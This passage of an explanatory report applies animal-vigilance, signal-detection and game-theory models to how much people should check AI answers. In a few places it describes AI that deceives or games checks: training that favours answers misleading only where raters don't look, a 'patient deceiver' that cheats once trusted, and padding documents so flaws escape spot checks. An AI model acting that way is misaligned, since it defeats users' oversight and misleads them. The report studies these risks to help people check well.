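When the chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, it makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the number that reach clients only halves, because the bookkeeper spends less time checking and finishes sooner. At an error rate of 0.5% or below, he shouldn't check at all, because even the first minute of checking would prevent less than $1 of loss.

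The values of p and L matter only through their product, so he should spend the same 6.9 minutes on a summary with a 2.5% chance of a $1,600 mistake as on one with a 10% chance of a $400 mistake. He should spend less time checking when his time is worth more. If a deadline made each minute worth $4, he should spend 2.5 minutes on a summary with a 10% chance of error. The ibex that had extra food were in the opposite position, because they lost less by looking up.

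He gets most of the gain from checking even if he doesn't find the best length of time exactly. At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check costs him $40 per summary on average, and checking for the best length of time reduces this to $15.89. The average cost is about $18 if he checks for half that time and about $19 if he checks for twice that time.

In the signal detection example, a better AI led to more undetected errors over part of the range, and in Lijo's model the number stayed level. Here it falls, though more slowly than the error rate. The difference from Lijo's model comes from the shape of one curve. Lijo assumes that every mistake is equally hard to find, so the share still hidden shrinks exponentially, as it does for the hawk and the flock. The curve 1/(1 + αs) describes a mixture, in which the first minutes find the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. (It is exactly what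 results if each mistake has its own exponential curve and the rates of discovery themselves follow an exponential distribution with average α.)

With Lijo's curve and the same numbers, the bookkeeper should check for 6.0 minutes when the error rate is 10% and 3.2 minutes when it is 2.5%, close to the times in the table. But he would miss only 5 mistakes per 1,000 summaries in both cases, instead of 22 and 11. So the recommended checking time changes fairly little with the choice of curve, but the predicted number of missed mistakes depends heavily on how hard the last ones are to find.

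### Why checking time says little about care

The same formula shows what the bookkeeper should do if his checks become more or less effective. The next table keeps the error rate at 10%.

| Minutes needed to find half the mistakes | Best checking time, in minutes | Share of mistakes he finds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 8.3 | 29% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 89% |

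As a bookkeeper gets faster at finding mistakes, the time he should spend checking first rises and then falls, but the share of mistakes he finds keeps rising. Brown's formula predicts the same rise and fall in checking time for animals. Two bookkeepers can therefore spend the same time checking for opposite reasons. One who needs half a minute to find half the mistakes should check for about 4 minutes, and he will find 89% of them. One who needs about 31 minutes to find half should also check for about 4 minutes, but he will find only 11%.

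An employer who timed them would see no difference. Similarly, staff who check less after getting a tool that links each figure to its receipt may need less time to check. Staff may also check less because the AI's answers have become too complicated to follow, which is much more worrying.

### When the worker and the employer want different things

The bookkeeper could also write the summaries himself. If he can write one without mistakes in 12 minutes, he shouldn't use a chatbot that costs him $15.89 in checking and mistakes. An animal makes a similar choice when it leaves a dangerous place to feed elsewhere.

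*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, includes this option in its model. A worker who finds a mistake in the AI's work does the task again herself, and she may fail too. The paper's main numerical example uses the same curve for finding errors as Brown's formula and leads to the same kind of square-root rule. They chose this curve because it is easy to work with.

The worker and her employer have different stakes. In the example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of her effort, for instance through higher pay. The worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time.

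Take a worker for whom the task is 1.5 units of effort, and who would find only 23% of the AI's mistakes if she made the greatest possible checking effort, which is 1 unit. The model's formulas then give these values:

| | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the task herself | 75% | 3.00 | 7.05 |
| She uses the AI and checks as hard as she can | 71% | 2.83 | 6.14 |
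| She uses the AI and doesn't check | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |

She will use the AI without checking, which is the worst of the three options for her employer. She will do so because checking is hard for her, finds few errors and mostly benefits someone else, not because she is lazy or mistaken about the AI.

A small improvement in the AI can also change the choice abruptly. Suppose she has a colleague who is slightly quicker, so the task takes him 1.3 units of effort. He gets 3.20 from doing it himself and 3.10 from using the AI, so he works by hand. If the AI's success rate then rises from 65% to 66%, using it gets him 3.24, and he gives it every task, unchecked. The chance of success falls from 75% to 66%, and his employer loses almost 2 while he gains 0.04.

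The switch is all or nothing because, in the model, each additional task the worker gives to the AI changes his payoff by the same amount. If delegating one more task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows as workers delegate more, some workers use the AI for only part of their work, and the change becomes more gradual. Some workers still delegate more than their employer would like.

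One remedy is to pay workers for checking, if the employer can see it. The paper's illustration uses a bonus of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, which would lead the first worker to use about 29% of her maximum effort. After paying the bonus, her employer would get a value of about 5.29, up from 4.90 but still far below 7.05. Another remedy is to train workers to find mistakes. In most of the cases in the paper's example, this is a cheaper way to reach the employer's standard than training them to do the task faster. But a worker who gets slightly better at checking may switch from doing the work herself to checking the AI's before she is good enough for the employer to benefit.

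These results come from a model with numbers chosen to make the switches visible. Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time per case. The AI by itself did so in 36.8%. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this calculation as an example of how to fit the model to data. It can't show that clinicians check as the model predicts, because it assumes that this one did.

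### When blame makes a better AI worse

The quicker worker accepted a less accurate AI's answers because it saved him effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) shows that people can do the same even when it saves no effort, if they would rather be wrong together with an AI than wrong alone.

A hypothetical doctor judges whether scans are normal, and 60% of them are. She is right 80% of the time on her own, and she also sees an AI's verdict. She values being right at 1, being wrong along with the AI at −1, and being wrong after overruling it at −3.

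If the AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, her best policy is to call a scan abnormal only when both she and the AI think it is. This policy is right 81% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises just above 75%, she should follow the AI every time, and her accuracy falls to 75%. Her accuracy won't return to 81% until the AI is right 81% of the time.

The change comes from the cases in which the AI calls a scan abnormal and she thinks it is normal. When the AI's accuracy is 75%, two in three of these scans are normal. If she overrules the AI, she has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of losing 3. If she agrees with it, she has a 1/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 2/3 chance of losing 1. Either way, she loses 1/3 on average. If the AI improves any further, she will agree with it, even though she still thinks it is probably wrong.

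The drop disappears when the extra penalty for being wrong alone equals the extra reward for being right alone. If the reward is larger, a slight improvement in the doctor's own skill can instead lead her to ignore an AI that would have helped. Lagziel and Tsodikovich therefore suggest that whoever cares about the final decision should adjust the rewards and penalties. A hospital could do this by judging doctors only on whether they were right, regardless of whether the AI agreed.

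Courts may already be making it harder to share blame with an AI. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

### Sharing the watch

Animals in a group can benefit from one another's vigilance, and people who use the same AI output can benefit from one another's checks. This gives everyone a reason to leave the checking to somebody else. Some animal groups deal with this problem by having every member keep a low-level lookout. In others, such as meerkat groups, one animal stands guard while the rest feed.

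Pilgrim and colleagues argue that whether animals should share the watching or leave it to one depends on how the burden grows as an animal watches more. In an open field, an occasional glance takes little time from feeding, but an animal that watched constantly would starve, so it is more efficient for everyone to glance. Where there is a tree to climb, climbing takes most of the effort and watching from the top adds little, so it is better for one animal to do all the watching. They speculate that the same pattern may explain why people have both neighbourhood watches and lifeguards.

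An office that uses AI summaries could apply the same reasoning. Any colleague can notice a client's misspelt name, so it makes sense for everyone to look out for such mistakes. To check a claim about tax law, someone must first find and understand the law, but checking similar claims then takes little extra time, so one trained person could do it for everyone.

The model assumes that each animal looks up independently of the others. If ten colleagues each have a 20% chance of finding a given mistake and they check independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds it. If they all skim the same page and trust the same confident sentence, that chance could stay close to 20%.

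### Where the comparison fails

In Brown's model, an animal risks losing its whole remaining future to a predator each time it feeds, which is why F appears in the formula. Most AI errors are not that final. The bookkeeper loses $400 and goes back to work. He can make the same mistake several times in a year, so it makes sense for him to add up his losses and accept some of them.

Some errors are closer to a death, such as taking a fatal dose of a medicine or transferring a family's savings to a thief. The formula can represent these with a very large L. If the loss were equivalent to $4 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the answer is wrong would justify about 87 minutes of the bookkeeper's kind of checking. The person should instead look for a more effective check, such as calling a pharmacist. An average is also a poor guide when the person could not recover from one bad outcome.

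People also survive their mistakes with AI, so they can learn from them. The bookkeeper can revise his estimate of the error rate when a client complains, whereas an animal that dies cannot. But natural selection has shaped how ibex respond to danger over a very long time, by removing the ones that responded badly, and nothing comparable has prepared people for chatbots. The ibex experiment is therefore evidence that the model describes ibex, but it gives little reason to expect that people will check AI in the same way.

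Timing also matters more to animals than to someone checking a summary, because a bird that looks up a minute too early will miss the hawk, while a mistake in a summary stays on the page until someone finds it. Someone supervising an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, is more like the bird. If the agent deletes the wrong files at 3 o'clock, a careful review at 5 may be too late. In Beauchamp and Ruxton's simulation, the best response to more frequent attacks was to look for slightly longer each time and leave much shorter gaps between looks.

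The bookkeeper's rule makes the same two assumptions as the volunteer's. It treats the danger as fixed, although predators and manipulators can both adapt, and it prices each extra minute of checking at $1, even if he has 300 summaries to check in one afternoon.

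## The case that more danger can justify less checking

Under both the volunteer's rule and the bookkeeper's rule, a person should check more when the AI is wrong more often, but each rule applies to one answer at a time. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, following the bookkeeper's rule for his afternoon's 300 summaries would take more than 34 hours of checking.

Biologists who modelled repeated danger found that, in some circumstances, an animal in a more dangerous place should be less careful.

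### Rare danger and constant danger

*Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior* (Lima and Bednekoff, 1999) proposed the risk allocation hypothesis, which concerns animals that have to eat while living through alternating periods of high and low danger. An animal can hide and feed later if predators come rarely and leave soon, but it has to feed despite them if they are there most of the time.

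Lima and Bednekoff therefore predict that animals will be most cautious when danger is brief and infrequent. As dangerous periods become longer or more common, an animal should be less cautious during them and almost stop watching during the few safe periods so that it can eat as much as possible. But the worse the dangerous periods are compared with the safe ones, the more caution the animal should save for them.

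Tests on live animals have given mixed results. Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues (2002), in *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, moved tadpoles between tubs with and without a caged dragonfly larva, which preys on them. The tadpoles spent 17%, 50% or 83% of their time near the predator. They were less active when the predator was present, but those that spent more time at risk were no bolder than the others. Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, found partial support in snails. Snails raised in water scented with crushed snails, a reliable sign of predators, reacted less when the researcher added more of the scent, but they also reacted less to plain water.

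In *The paradox of risk allocation*, Ferrari, Sih and Chivers (2009) reviewed the earlier experiments and found that they more often supported the hypothesis when animals had more time to learn how dangerous their surroundings were. But animals may behave as the hypothesis predicts without forming any expectations about danger. In *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*, Luttbeg (2015) used computer simulations to trace the pattern to how much energy an animal had and how many chances to feed remained. Similarly, a bookkeeper might skip checks because it is four o'clock and he has 100 summaries left, without any view about the chatbot's error rate.

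### Why a hungry animal should ignore more alarms

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, added repeated choices to the standard threshold rule. In each period of their model, an animal uses one unit of its energy reserves, notices a sign of danger that may be faint or strong, and then either feeds or flees. Feeding brings in two units, for a net gain of one, but kills the animal if a predator is present. Fleeing is safe but brings in nothing, so the animal's reserves fall by one. The animal starves if its reserves reach zero and can breed once they reach ten.

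The researchers calculated how strong a sign of a predator should be before the animal flees. The lower its reserves, the stronger the sign should be, because a hungry animal needs the food more. At every level of reserves, this threshold also rises as the chance of a predator increases from 5% to 10% to 20%. The animal should therefore keep feeding despite some signs that would make it flee in a safer place, whereas the standard rule recommends fleeing at weaker signs when predators are more likely.

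The standard rule goes wrong here because it treats the payoffs as fixed. Suppose an animal has five units of reserves and faces a 10% chance of a predator in each period. Its chance of eventually breeding is 90% if it feeds safely, 86% if it flees, and zero if a predator catches it. If predators become more common, the animal will face more danger at future meals as well as this one. Escaping now is worth less because the animal is more likely to die later, and the unit of energy it loses by fleeing is harder to regain.

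McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, showed that the reversal doesn't depend on starvation. Let θ be the chance that an animal ever raises its reserves by one unit. It can do so by feeding safely now, with probability b. Or it can flee, with probability a, and then it has to gain two units to reach the same level. So:

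θ = b + aθ²

The best threshold maximizes θ. The table applies this formula with McNamara and Trimmer's signal strengths. Its last row shows an animal that follows the standard rule, using payoffs that were correct when the chance of a predator was 5%.

| Chance of a predator | Threshold | Harmless signs it flees from | Predators it flees from | Chance of ever gaining one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
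| 5% | Best | 30% | 93% | 99% |
| 20% | Best | 22% | 89% | 93% |
| 20% | Standard rule, old payoffs | 60% | 99% | 48% |

The animal in the last row escapes almost every predator, but it flees about twice as often as it feeds, so its reserves tend to fall.

The reversal requires two conditions. First, fleeing must use up reserves, so that the animal has to face the danger more often later. If fleeing left its reserves unchanged, the standard rule would hold. Second, the danger must persist. If a hawk will soon move on, the animal should wait for it to leave.

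The pattern also changes if the animal might die of something it can't control, such as disease. Trimmer and colleagues found that the best threshold for fleeing then falls at first as predators become more common, and later rises. When predators are rare, most alarms are false, and each flight gives disease more time to kill the animal before it breeds, so it should flee only from strong signs. When predators are somewhat more common, moderate signs are more likely to be real and the animal can still make up the food it loses, so it should flee from those too. When predators are very common, fleeing that often would lose it more food than it could make up, so it should again wait for stronger signs.

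Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed other models of repeated encounters, including models of how animals choose prey and mates. In these models, more bad options can make an animal either more or less willing to accept what it meets. It becomes more willing only when the bad options are merely worse than the alternatives, rather than harmful in themselves. For example, if someone asks an AI for logo designs and most of them are dull, she should settle for a fairly good one, because the next will probably be worse. But if she asks it for doses of medicine, a larger share of wrong answers should not make her more willing to accept one.

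### Which AI users are in the same position

Most people who use AI don't meet the conditions for the full reversal. The tenant has one question about one lease, and paying a solicitor doesn't force her to act on more chatbot answers to earn the money back. Someone who throws away a suspicious answer and asks again has lost only a minute. The standard rule still applies to both.

A freelance translator could come closer to this case. Suppose all her work comes through one website, which will close her account after a single serious mistake. She translates with an AI, and on days when she checks everything carefully, she finishes so few jobs that she earns less than she spends. She then has to make up the loss by delivering more AI translations, any of which could contain a mistake that gets her account closed. If the AI gets worse and stays worse, she may have to check less to pay the rent.

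If the developer is likely to fix the problem next week, she should live on her savings and check everything until then. She may also be able to translate by hand or switch to a better AI, whereas the animals in the model have no other way to eat. The model supports less checking only for people who have no good alternative to the AI and little to live on while they check everything.

### One hour for twenty answers

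Many more people have a milder version of the problem, in which no single mistake would ruin them but their time for checking is limited. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey of scientists who said that AI saved them time. Of these, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

In an example made up for this report, the bookkeeper has 60 minutes to check twenty AI outputs. A mistake would cost $400 in ten of them and $25 in the other ten. Each has a 10% chance of containing a mistake. He finds mistakes as quickly as before (α is 0.5), so the expected loss from an output that he checks for s minutes is again pL/(1 + αs).

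He should use each minute where it prevents the largest loss. At first, checking saves $20 a minute on a high-stakes output and $1.25 a minute on a low-stakes one. The saving on a high-stakes output shrinks as he finds the easier mistakes, and after six minutes it is also $1.25 a minute. Checking every high-stakes output for six minutes takes his whole hour. The best plan is therefore to do that and leave the low-stakes outputs unchecked, which reduces his expected loss from $425 to $125. If he checked all twenty outputs for three minutes each, his expected loss would be $170.

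Suppose that every error rate doubles to 20%. Each minute of checking then saves twice as much on both kinds of output, so the best plan for his hour stays the same, though his expected loss doubles to $250. If he could buy as much time as he wanted at $1 a minute, the square-root rule would have him increase his checking from 72 minutes to 118. With only an hour, he was already making the best use of his time, but an employer who saw him check for just as long after the change might think he hadn't noticed it.

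The plan does change if the mix of outputs changes, in the way Lima and Bednekoff predict for animals. The next table keeps the total at twenty outputs and 60 minutes, with a 10% error rate.

| High-stakes outputs | Minutes on each high-stakes output | Minutes on each low-stakes output | Share of high-stakes mistakes he finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
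| 20 | 3 | – | 60% |

As dangerous outputs become more common, he should check each of them less.

When the error rates double, one more minute of checking becomes worth $2.50 instead of $1.25. Economists call this value the shadow price of his time, and Kuhle uses the same idea for readers with limited attention. A higher shadow price doesn't change how he should divide the hour, but it is a reason to find more time for checking or to use the AI for fewer tasks.

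*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated people reading answers written by humans and by ChatGPT, with limited effort that partly recovered between sessions. These simulated readers checked 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% when their effort was unlimited. Halving the checks raised the simulation's measure of bad outcomes by only 4 percentage points. This result describes simulated readers rather than real ones, and it depends on assumed values, such as an 80% chance that a check is correct. The simulated readers also saw answers one at a time, and once their effort ran out, they accepted answers they would have preferred to check. The bookkeeper can do better than they did by sorting his outputs before he starts checking.

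### Why longer documents need more checks

A reader can face the same shortage within a single document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how confident a reader should be in an AI-written document after checking some of its claims and finding nothing wrong. In their main example, the document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. The reader picks claims to check at random, and the checks are always correct.

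If she checks b of n claims, a bad document passes when she happens to miss both false ones. The probability of this, which they call q, is:

q = [(n − b)(n − b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

By Bayes' rule, her confidence after a pass should be 1/(1 + q). To reach 80% confidence, she has to check 5 of 10 claims, but 40 of 80. To reach 90%, she has to check 7 of 10, or 53 of 80.

If she always checks five claims, a bad document with 10 claims passes 22% of the time and a bad one with 80 claims passes 88% of the time. A pass should raise her confidence from 50% to 82% for the short document, but only to 53% for the long one. An AI, or anyone using one, can therefore make a flawed document more likely to pass by adding true statements.

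Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by sampling claims from two collections that human fact-checkers had already labelled. This tests the arithmetic more than the assumptions. A real reader can start with the claims that seem odd or matter most, which should work better than choosing at random. But her checks will sometimes miss errors, and a longer document may be more likely to contain them. When the number of false claims grew in proportion to length, confidence after five checks fell much less, from 82% to 76%.

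The model also implies that a small check may not be worth making. Suppose using a bad document does four times as much harm as using a sound one does good. The reader should then use a document only if she is at least 80% confident it is sound. Five checks on an 80-claim document can't make her that confident, so she will reject it whether or not she finds a mistake. She would do better to ask the AI for a ten-claim version, or to check only the few claims she needs and ignore the rest.

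### Signs of safety and signs of danger

Information is useful only if it might change what someone does. *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to animals with limited attention for the cues around them. It defines a danger cue as one that gives precise information about risk when risk is high, such as the smell of a nearby predator, and a safety cue as one that does so when risk is low. For example, songbirds may fall silent at moderate danger and sing more as the danger drops below that level.

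In their model, risk varies between 0 and 1 and an animal decides how hard to look for food. Midway through the season, it should hide whenever the risk is above about 0.4. A cue that distinguishes a risk of 0.6 from one of 0.9 is therefore useless, because the animal would hide in either case, but one that distinguishes 0.1 from 0.3 can help it decide whether to go out. Animals that attended only to safety cues generally had more offspring than those that attended only to danger cues, especially when predators were deadlier.

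The same reasoning can help someone who has little time for checking. A nurse who already looks up every dose a chatbot suggests gains little from a sign that one of them is wrong. A reliable sign that a dose is right, such as an exact match with the hospital's list, would let her skip the longer check and spend the time on another patient. Similarly, a total that matches the bank statement could let the bookkeeper skip a longer check.

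Danger cues are more useful than safety cues to people who would otherwise accept the answer. Someone who takes a chatbot's film suggestions without checking gains nothing from further assurance, but a warning that the film is very violent could change her mind. Luttbeg and colleagues make the same exception for animals that must keep feeding because they may starve. The translator who can't check most of her work is in a similar position and should watch for obvious signs of trouble.

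### Relying on other people's checks

The behaviour of others can also be a sign of safety. House finches return to feeding sooner when they see other birds feeding, and an office worker may feel safer using an AI summary that her colleagues already use. If some of them have checked it, she has less reason to check it herself.

But they can reason the same way and leave the checking to her. The bookkeeper's numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose ten colleagues use the same summary, which has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would cost each of them $400. Their time is worth $1 a minute, and each can continue checking where the last one stopped.

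If each considers only his own loss, they will stop after 6.9 minutes in total, as one person working alone would. Any further minute would save the person who spent it less than $1 but would save the group up to ten times as much. Together they should check for about 26 minutes. This would reduce each person's expected loss from $8.94 to $2.83, and each would need to contribute less than three minutes.

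More danger can also justify less checking by most of a group. Pilgrim and colleagues find that a growing threat from predators can make it worthwhile for a group to switch from a shared watch to a single guard. Similarly, an office might hand its tax claims to one trained checker only once AI mistakes about tax became common enough, and everyone else should then check those claims less.

Experiments suggest that sharing the work can cancel the benefit of having a second checker. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews studies in which pairs of people monitored an automated system. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In two studies of a simulated chemical plant, people checked fewer of the system's decisions when they had a partner, and in one of these studies, the pair together checked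 no more decisions than one person working alone.

This weakens the sign of safety the office worker was relying on. If each of ten colleagues uses the summary because the other nine do, its popularity is not evidence that the figures are right.

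## The case for treating the adviser as having motives

All the models so far start from an error rate, which is wrong if the advice may serve someone else's interests. If the tenant's chatbot belongs to her letting agency, she needs to ask what the agency wants, and what it would do if it knew that tenants never checked.

### Why a speaker's interests matter

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation from others, which they call epistemic vigilance. They point out that other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so we could benefit from believing them without ever judging their competence. The bigger problem is that their interests may differ from ours. A listener wants to hear something true and relevant, but a speaker wants to produce some effect on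 the listener, and a false statement may do that better. Listeners with no defence against this could lose more from communication than they gained.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We walk close to strangers without fear, but we keep track of where they are going, usually almost without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

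Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read made-up definitions such as "A Monishna is a star" and then learned whether each was true. Those who were distracted while learning that a definition was false tended to remember it as true, as if they had believed it automatically. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. A tenant asking about her own lease is more like the participants in the later study.

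The argument needs to give more weight to the adviser's competence when it is applied to AI. Human advisers are wrong about as often as the people they advise, because both come from the same population, but an AI may be wrong much more or much less often than its user. The point about interests also applies to the companies that build chatbots, run them or pay to appear in their answers.

### How much an incentive should reduce belief

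Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, work out how far a listener should believe advice from someone who may gain from it. In their model, the adviser values an action as follows:

Adviser's value = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (adviser's own gain)

Here λ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (cares only about the listener). The adviser tends to recommend actions with a high value. The listener knows this and uses Bayes' rule to infer from the recommendation how good the action probably is.

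For example, suppose an acquaintance recommends a credit card that is worth 1 to you if it is good and −1 if it is bad. His λ is 0.3, so he is fairly selfish. If he gets nothing for recommending it, he values a good card at 0.3 and a bad one at −0.3, and he will recommend only a good one. Now suppose he gets a referral bonus worth 1 to him. He values a bad card at −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, so he will recommend the card whether it is good or bad, and you learn nothing from his advice. If your partner has a λ of 0.8, she values a bad card at −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 even with the bonus, so you can still believe her. (Advisers in the full model choose with some randomness, which makes belief fall gradually as the bonus grows.)

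Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 77 people, who imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a card. Participants rated the card after learning that the adviser would get a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They thought less of the card as the bonus rose, particularly when the adviser was a stranger. Some ratings of the stranger's card fell below neutral, so participants were treating those recommendations as warnings.

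*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tests the model on a larger scale, with 626 people and added scenarios about houses and medicines. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's predictions closely tracked participants' average ratings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But a much simpler rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence fitted the individual ratings about as well, so people could have produced these results without reasoning about why the adviser spoke.

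A second experiment, with 555 people, tested the two explanations against each other by making adviser and listener gain together. In the credit card scenario, for instance, they split the referral bonus equally. The simple rule still predicts that a larger bonus will reduce trust, but participants trusted the advice more as the bonus rose, as the full model predicts. The researchers had explained the shared rewards and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them. They also acknowledge that people might switch between simple rules to suit the situation.

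These experiments suggest that people reason sensibly about motives when someone tells them what the motives are. But the tenant may not know that the agency owns the chatbot, let alone how much the agency would gain if she stayed.

### A game between the tenant and the agency

An incentive also affects how often the agency will mislead tenants, and this depends on how often they check. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose a tenant loses c = 1 by checking, which always reveals manipulation in time for her to avoid the harm, and loses L = 50 from an undetected manipulation. If the agency manipulates an answer, it gains G = 1 if she doesn't check and loses P = 9 if she checks, perhaps in refunds and lost customers. Each side compares only its own payoffs, so the two sides can use different units.

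| | The agency is honest | The agency manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **She checks** | Tenant −1, agency 0 | Tenant −1, agency −9 |
| **She doesn't check** | Tenant 0, agency 0 | Tenant −50, agency +1 |

If tenants never checked, the agency would always manipulate. Tenants would then always check, the agency would stop, and tenants would have no reason to keep checking. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, tenants check some of the time and the agency manipulates some of the time, at rates where neither side can gain by changing.

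Let x be the share of answers that tenants check and q the share that the agency manipulates. The agency is indifferent between honesty and manipulation when its expected gain equals its expected penalty:

(1 − x)G = xP, so x = G / (G + P) = 1/10

Tenants are indifferent when the cost of a check equals the expected loss from skipping it:

c = qL, so q = c / L = 1/50

Tenants therefore check 10% of answers, and the agency manipulates 2% of them. The next table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

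| | Answers tenants check | Answers the agency manipulates | Tenant's average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 2% | 1 |
| Checks cost half as much (c = 0.5) | 10% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Manipulation does twice the harm (L = 100) | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| The penalty is 11 times larger (P = 99) | 1% | 2% | 1 |

Cheaper checks reduce manipulation without increasing checking. If checks cost half as much while the agency still manipulated 2% of answers, every tenant would want to check. The agency would then lose by manipulating, so it would cut back to 1%, where checking is barely worthwhile again. The rate of checking would return to 10% because it depends only on what the agency stands to gain and lose. For the same reason, a larger penalty makes tenants check less and doesn't change the rate of manipulation.

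In every row, the tenant loses as much on average as if she had checked every answer. She could do much better if somebody committed to checking at a fixed rate. Suppose a tenants' charity announced that it would check a random 11% of the agency's answers and impose the same penalty. The agency would then lose 0.1 on average from each manipulation (0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9), so it would stop manipulating answers. The average loss from checking would be only 0.11 per answer. Tenants couldn't achieve this on their own, because once the agency was honest, each would save time by leaving the checks to others.

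These results also depend on how often a check catches manipulation. If checks caught only half of manipulations, tenants would have to check 20% of answers to keep the agency indifferent, and the agency would manipulate 4% of answers. If checks caught fewer than 10%, the agency would gain from manipulation even if tenants checked every answer.

### When nobody responds to the checks

The game assumes that the manipulator adjusts to how often people check. A chatbot that gives the same answers whether or not anyone checks them is not a player in the game, even if its answers are biased. Its rate of manipulation is then a base rate, and the volunteer's rule applies. If all answers look alike, the tenant should check every one when the rate is above 2% and none when it is below. Cheaper checks would lead the tenant to check more or the same amount, but would not change the rate of manipulation.

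But the agency can rewrite the chatbot's instructions when complaints rise, and an advertiser can pay for more favourable wording when nobody seems to notice. Both are strategic players, even if the chatbot isn't. They respond to how the average user behaves, so one tenant who checks more carefully protects herself without making the agency noticeably more honest.

Training could produce a similar response without anybody planning it. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, note that this can reward answers that merely agree with the user. If raters check only some kinds of claim, training could also favour answers that mislead only on the others. The tenant would then face a system that had adapted to common checks, although it wouldn't adapt further to hers.

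### Trust as checking less often

The inspection game treats each answer separately, but people often use the same assistant for months. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, define trust in such a relationship as checking less often. Someone who trusts a partner checks every action at first and then, after enough good behaviour, only occasionally.

They study this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they cooperate throughout. If both cooperate, each gets 1 per round. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Finding out what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

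The constant checker plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its partner's last move, and it checks every round. Over 50 rounds with a partner of the same kind, checking reduces its payoff by 12.5, to 37.5. The truster checks every round until its partner has cooperated three times, and then checks only one round in four. With a partner of the same kind, checking reduces its payoff by about 3.7, to about 46.3.

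The patient deceiver cooperates for the first three rounds and then cheats in every round. The truster stops cooperating as soon as a check reveals the cheating. The table uses the same payoffs and shows how much the deceiver can gain over the remaining 47 rounds.

| How often the truster checks | Average number of rounds the deceiver cheats the truster | Deceiver's gain | Gain if it had stayed honest |
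|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 4 | 4 | 8 | 47 |
| 1 round in 10 | 10 | 20 | 47 |
| 1 round in 50 | 31 | 61 | 47 |

A deceiver gains by cheating when the truster checks fewer than about one round in 29. Even if the truster checks one round in four, a deceiver who knows that six or fewer rounds remain will gain by cheating, because it has little future cooperation left to lose. It can also gain by cheating on a question with unusually high stakes.

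Han and colleagues simulated a population in which players copy strategies that do well. Trusters were the most common type when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. They did best at an intermediate rate of checking, since frequent checks wasted effort and rare ones let deceivers exploit them for longer. When relationships lasted only about 20 rounds and the stakes were very high, trusters almost vanished and patient deceivers took over. The simulation assumes that deceivers know exactly when trust begins, which puts trusters at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues therefore advise people not to reveal when they begin to trust.

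The bookkeeper could apply this by checking all of a new chatbot's summaries at first and a random sample later. He should keep the sample unpredictable and still check every summary where a mistake would be very expensive, however good the chatbot's record.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and to players who sometimes cheat by accident. Two constant checkers who play tit-for-tat can keep retaliating against each other long after one accident. A truster often misses the accident and keeps cooperating. Trusters remained common when 5% of actions were accidental. This advantage doesn't carry over well to AI advice, because a chatbot won't retaliate when the bookkeeper rejects a summary, and he still loses money on any honest mistake he misses.

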